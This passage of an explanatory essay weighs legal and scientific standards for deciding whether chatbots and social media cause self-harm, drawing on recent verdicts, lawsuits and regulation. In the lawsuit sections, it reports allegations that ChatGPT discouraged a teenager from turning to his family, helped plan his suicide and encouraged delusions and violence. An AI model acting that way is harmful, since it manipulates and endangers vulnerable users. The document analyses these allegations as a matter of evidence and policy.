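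Courts have since made exceptions. A defendant may be liable if its conduct produced an uncontrollable impulse, or if it had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does. Many courts now also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable. OpenAI's estimate of how many users write about suicidal plans could matter because it shows the company knew such conversations were happening.

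Foreseeability differs from scientific causation. A company may foresee that some users will kill themselves and still have no influence on whether they do. The old doctrine could also defeat a family's claim even if a perfect experiment had shown that the user would not have died without the chatbot.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest precedent is the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and contributed to her depression and anxiety. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial. US law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers blamed design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay.

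Meta and Google asked Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court to dismiss the case before trial. She refused in a *Minute Order* (2025), because the plaintiff, K.G.M., had testified that features of their platforms harmed her and an expert had concluded that the features could cause such harm. Kuhl agreed with Google that the causal questions were complex, but left them to the jury.

Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury internal documents about attracting children. In one, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which did not mention social media. According to YouTube's data, she watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling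 videos, for an average of about a minute a day.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports a 10–2 vote. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, the jury found that the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm", and that its failure to warn was too. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

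California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor in causing harm as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the plaintiff has to persuade the jury that it would not have. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) therefore draw too sharp a contrast in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* when they write that K.G.M. did not have to prove that social media caused her struggles, only that it was a substantial factor.

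Much of the most striking evidence did not bear on that question. Internal documents can show what executives knew and wanted, which is relevant to negligence, but they cannot show what K.G.M.'s health would have been without Instagram. Her own testimony was more relevant, though she could not observe this either. On the failure to warn, her mother testified that she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known of the dangers. This is direct evidence about what would have happened with a warning, but people are often wrong about what they would have done.

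Kuhl upheld the verdict in June 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes the ruling as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features caused the harm regardless of content. That finding means the jury was entitled to reach its conclusion, not that the judge independently confirmed it. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

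### Why some researchers object

The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi accepts that social media may have been one cause of K.G.M.'s problems and does not say that the jury was wrong. But in *What we're missing about the social media verdict*, she warns against concluding that social media causes mental illness on a large scale. In *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* (2026), she describes the causal evidence as "some, but not much". Trials in which people stopped using social media gave mixed results, while distress rose at American colleges after Facebook arrived.

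Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, give more reasons for caution. Most studies are correlational, and those that follow people over time generally find small or mixed effects. The US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also cite an analysis of pre-trial filings against social media companies, which found that the filings cited research selectively and used outdated studies. Another chapter of the same World Happiness Report (2026) argues, in contrast, that social media directly harms millions of adolescents and can also gradually make them more anxious or depressed.

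The jury and the sceptical researchers could both be right, because a product can seriously harm a few people while its average effect is close to zero. But when the average effect is that weak, researchers know little about who those few people are, so the jury had to rely heavily on one woman's history, with nothing to compare it to.

One step in Kuhl's ruling on the experts is also doubtful. Many of the studies found links between social media use and poor health without distinguishing what young people were viewing, and Kuhl thought this tended to suggest that design features were responsible. But such studies average over all content, so the harm could still come entirely from certain posts. This problem should be smaller in chatbot cases, because the company's own model writes the replies. Plaintiffs can argue that the words are part of the product, though courts have yet to settle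 how far the law protects a chatbot's output.

Later cases have added almost no evidence. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that the next plaintiff in the Los Angeles proceeding settled with three companies and dropped the case against Meta in July. Two teenagers then settled with all the defendants by early November. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general. None of these settlements is a finding that social media caused harm. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies had decent defences on causation but were settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

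### Lawsuits over chatbots

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a user's death or self-harm. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in 2024, sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida. The judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury considered causation.

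The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. That count is hard to interpret without the chat log, because advice to contact a crisis line may also mention suicide.

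In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting round its safeguards.

Even if all of that is correct, it doesn't settle the matter. The law does not require a victim to have been healthy beforehand, and someone who already has suicidal thoughts may be easier to influence. The number of times a chatbot recommended help also doesn't show what effect its other replies had. But the parents' account, even if correct, would still leave open whether he would have died without ChatGPT. The complete log would help a jury judge that, but not with certainty.

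*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed with other lawyers on 14 October 2026. The group had already helped to file a dozen, many of which California's courts are handling together. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). A different kind of case alleges harm to people other than the chatbot's user (spillover), but not that the behaviour spread to others (contagion). In that case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known of his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented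 the attack.

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida's had done in June. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. For example, they say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

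The states may nevertheless have an easier task than the Raine family, because to win on deception they mainly have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, in a case about child predators. The state did not have to prove what caused a particular child's mental illness. A similar victory over OpenAI would show that its safety claims were misleading, but not how often ChatGPT caused self-harm.

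### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

Experts often judge whether an association is causal by using nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. In the social media cases, the psychologist Gary Goldfield reviewed pooled analyses of earlier studies, then applied Hill's considerations to them. The table applies the same considerations to chatbots and self-harm.

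| Viewpoint | Question | Evidence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Modest in the English school survey |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Partly; results vary with how people use chatbots |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | No; self-harm has many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | In some chat logs, but distress often precedes use |
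| Gradient | Does harm rise with exposure? | Heavy users tend to fare worse, but choose how much they use |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes; a chatbot can reinforce hopeless beliefs |
| Coherence | Does it fit other knowledge? | Broadly; national figures could hide a moderate effect |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Nobody has tested this for self-harm |
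| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Yes; some media coverage increases suicides |

Of Hill's viewpoints on causation, only temporality is strictly necessary, and he did not intend people to count how many are met. It is more useful to ask whether a rival explanation would produce the same findings. If distressed people simply choose to use chatbots, surveys will still agree (consistency) and heavy users will still fare worse than light users (gradient). Both therefore add little until researchers have dealt with self-selection. An experiment would add much more. On the present evidence, it is plausible that chatbots cause some self-harm, but researchers have not established it.

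Whether a judge allows an expert's testimony also depends on how broadly the expert defines the exposure and the harm. Goldfield combined several platforms and many kinds of mental distress, and Kuhl allowed the testimony. A federal judge in New York had earlier criticised experts for grouping autism, ADHD and other disorders together when they argued that a painkiller taken during pregnancy caused them. Grouping is especially risky with chatbots, because evidence that companion chatbots increase loneliness could be used to support a claim that homework chatbots cause suicide.

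Hill also thought that the strength of evidence needed depended on what people intended to do with it. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. Making people give up something they liked, such as cigarettes, would require very strong evidence.

### Why regulators can act on less

It can be sensible to act before there is proof in any individual case. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 after a trial found a relative risk of 1.92 for heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The formula gives a 48% chance that the drug caused a given case, so a patient relying on that figure alone would narrowly fail the courts' rule of thumb. But nearly half of the cases among people taking the drug were extra, which was ample reason to stop selling it.

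Regulators work with several standards, and most of them require less than a lawsuit like the Raines'.

| Standard | What the authority or plaintiff has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | The product probably harmed this person | K.G.M.'s lawsuit |
| Deception | The company misled people about safety | The state suits against OpenAI |
| Likelihood of harm | The practice is likely to cause serious harm | The EU's ban on harmful manipulation |
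| Duty to assess or report | The company did not do what the law requires | California's SB 243 |

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm may be to the user or to somebody else, so the ban could in principle cover spillover. The test is still fairly demanding, because the technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which is again a counterfactual. Trials that randomly assign a manipulative version of a chatbot could provide evidence of this for groups of users. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation.

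US law also has a standard based on likelihood. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of AI companions on children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

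California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes duties that do not depend on proof of harm. Operators of companion chatbots must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger.

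From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An increase in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the operator had become better at detecting distress, or just that it had more users. The reports will not show what happened to people after the referral.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and list the results of A/B tests among the data researchers may request. These requests could reveal company tests that would otherwise remain private, but the rules do not oblige a company to run a test or to link its users' data to hospital records.

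The right also applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Smaller AI companies may have far more emotionally dependent users and still fall below the threshold. Designated services do not always cooperate either. The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

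### What a drug-style system would add

Drug companies have to report serious suspected side effects, and US regulators can require further studies after a drug goes on sale. A similar system for chatbots would begin with a common incident form that records the model's version, the length of use and the person's earlier health. With permission, it would also include the complete chat log. This would fill some of the gaps in the reports that support groups and journalists now collect.

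Like the existing collections of cases, such reports could not give the rate of harm. Drug-safety researchers instead check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot concern self-harm, compared with 100 of 5,000 about all the others. The ratio of the odds is

(40/960) / (100/4,900) ≈ 2.0.

This would be a reason to investigate that chatbot, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot doubles the risk. The chatbot might have more distressed users, or a well-publicised lawsuit might have prompted more families to report.

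A regulator could then require a study with a publicly registered plan and a deadline, so that a company couldn't ignore a suspicion or withhold the result. The study would have to measure self-harm itself, not how often the chatbot recommends crisis lines.

Companies could release new models in stages, as happens with new drugs. They would first give the new version to a random group of users and compare that group with people still using the old one. If about 0.05% of adults attempt suicide in a month, detecting a rise of a fifth within a month would take roughly 860,000 people in each group. If only 5% of users agreed to link their health records, about 17 million people would have to receive the new model in the first stage. That is about 2% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, but it would be impossible for a small company. A month would also be too short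 to detect harm that develops slowly.

Chatbots differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison. Unlike a tablet's ingredients, a chatbot's replies depend on the user, and its maker may replace the model before a long study ends. Many chatbots also have no medical purpose, so there is no obvious illness or group of patients to test them on. The system would probably work best for AI companions and for major changes to a general chatbot's behaviour, since testing every small update would be impractical.

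### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case for acting early is that deaths are irreversible and good studies take years. Hundreds of millions of people may use a model before anyone has measured its effect on self-harm. Companies have little reason to look for harm if they control the data and regulators wait for proof. Some protections, such as preventing chatbots from encouraging suicidal users, would be worth having even if chatbots caused very few deaths.

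The first argument against a ban on AI companions is that some people would lose help. Some users believe that an AI companion stopped them from attempting suicide, though neither they nor the families who blame a chatbot for a death can be certain of its effect. Others have nobody else they are willing to talk to, and might move to a less careful service after a ban. Suddenly losing a companion can also cause distress. When California's governor signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's access to companion chatbots, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

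In 2004, the US drug regulator pooled 24 trials of antidepressants with more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide, but the regulator required its strongest warning, and prescriptions to young people fell. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that an indirect measure of suicide attempts among adolescents rose by about a fifth after the warning. Critics replied that the measure was poor and that other data showed no such rise. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm, even though it rested on randomised evidence, which nobody has for chatbots and self-harm.

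A simple calculation shows why the amount of evidence needed should depend on the measure. Suppose that a restriction would prevent H cases of self-harm if a chatbot is as dangerous as people fear, and would cause C cases among people who lose help whether or not it is. If *p* is the probability that the chatbot is that dangerous, the restriction reduces self-harm on average when

*p* > C / H.

If a ban would prevent 50 cases and cause 20, *p* has to exceed 40%. If a safer design would prevent 20 and cause one, 5% is enough. A ban that would cause more cases than it could prevent would not be justified on these grounds even if the danger were certain. The calculation counts only self-harm, so it leaves out the value of free expression and ordinary companionship, and nobody yet has good estimates of H or C.

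Those uncertainties are a reason to prefer measures that burden users little and produce better evidence. The case for incident reports, access to data and randomised tests of safer designs is already strong. A ban on AI companions for adults needs much better evidence that it would prevent harm and would not leave the people who now rely on them worse off. Limits for children are harder to judge, because children may be more vulnerable but may also be less able to find help elsewhere. If regulators impose such limits, they could introduce them in some randomly chosen regions first and compare self-harm rates there with those elsewhere.
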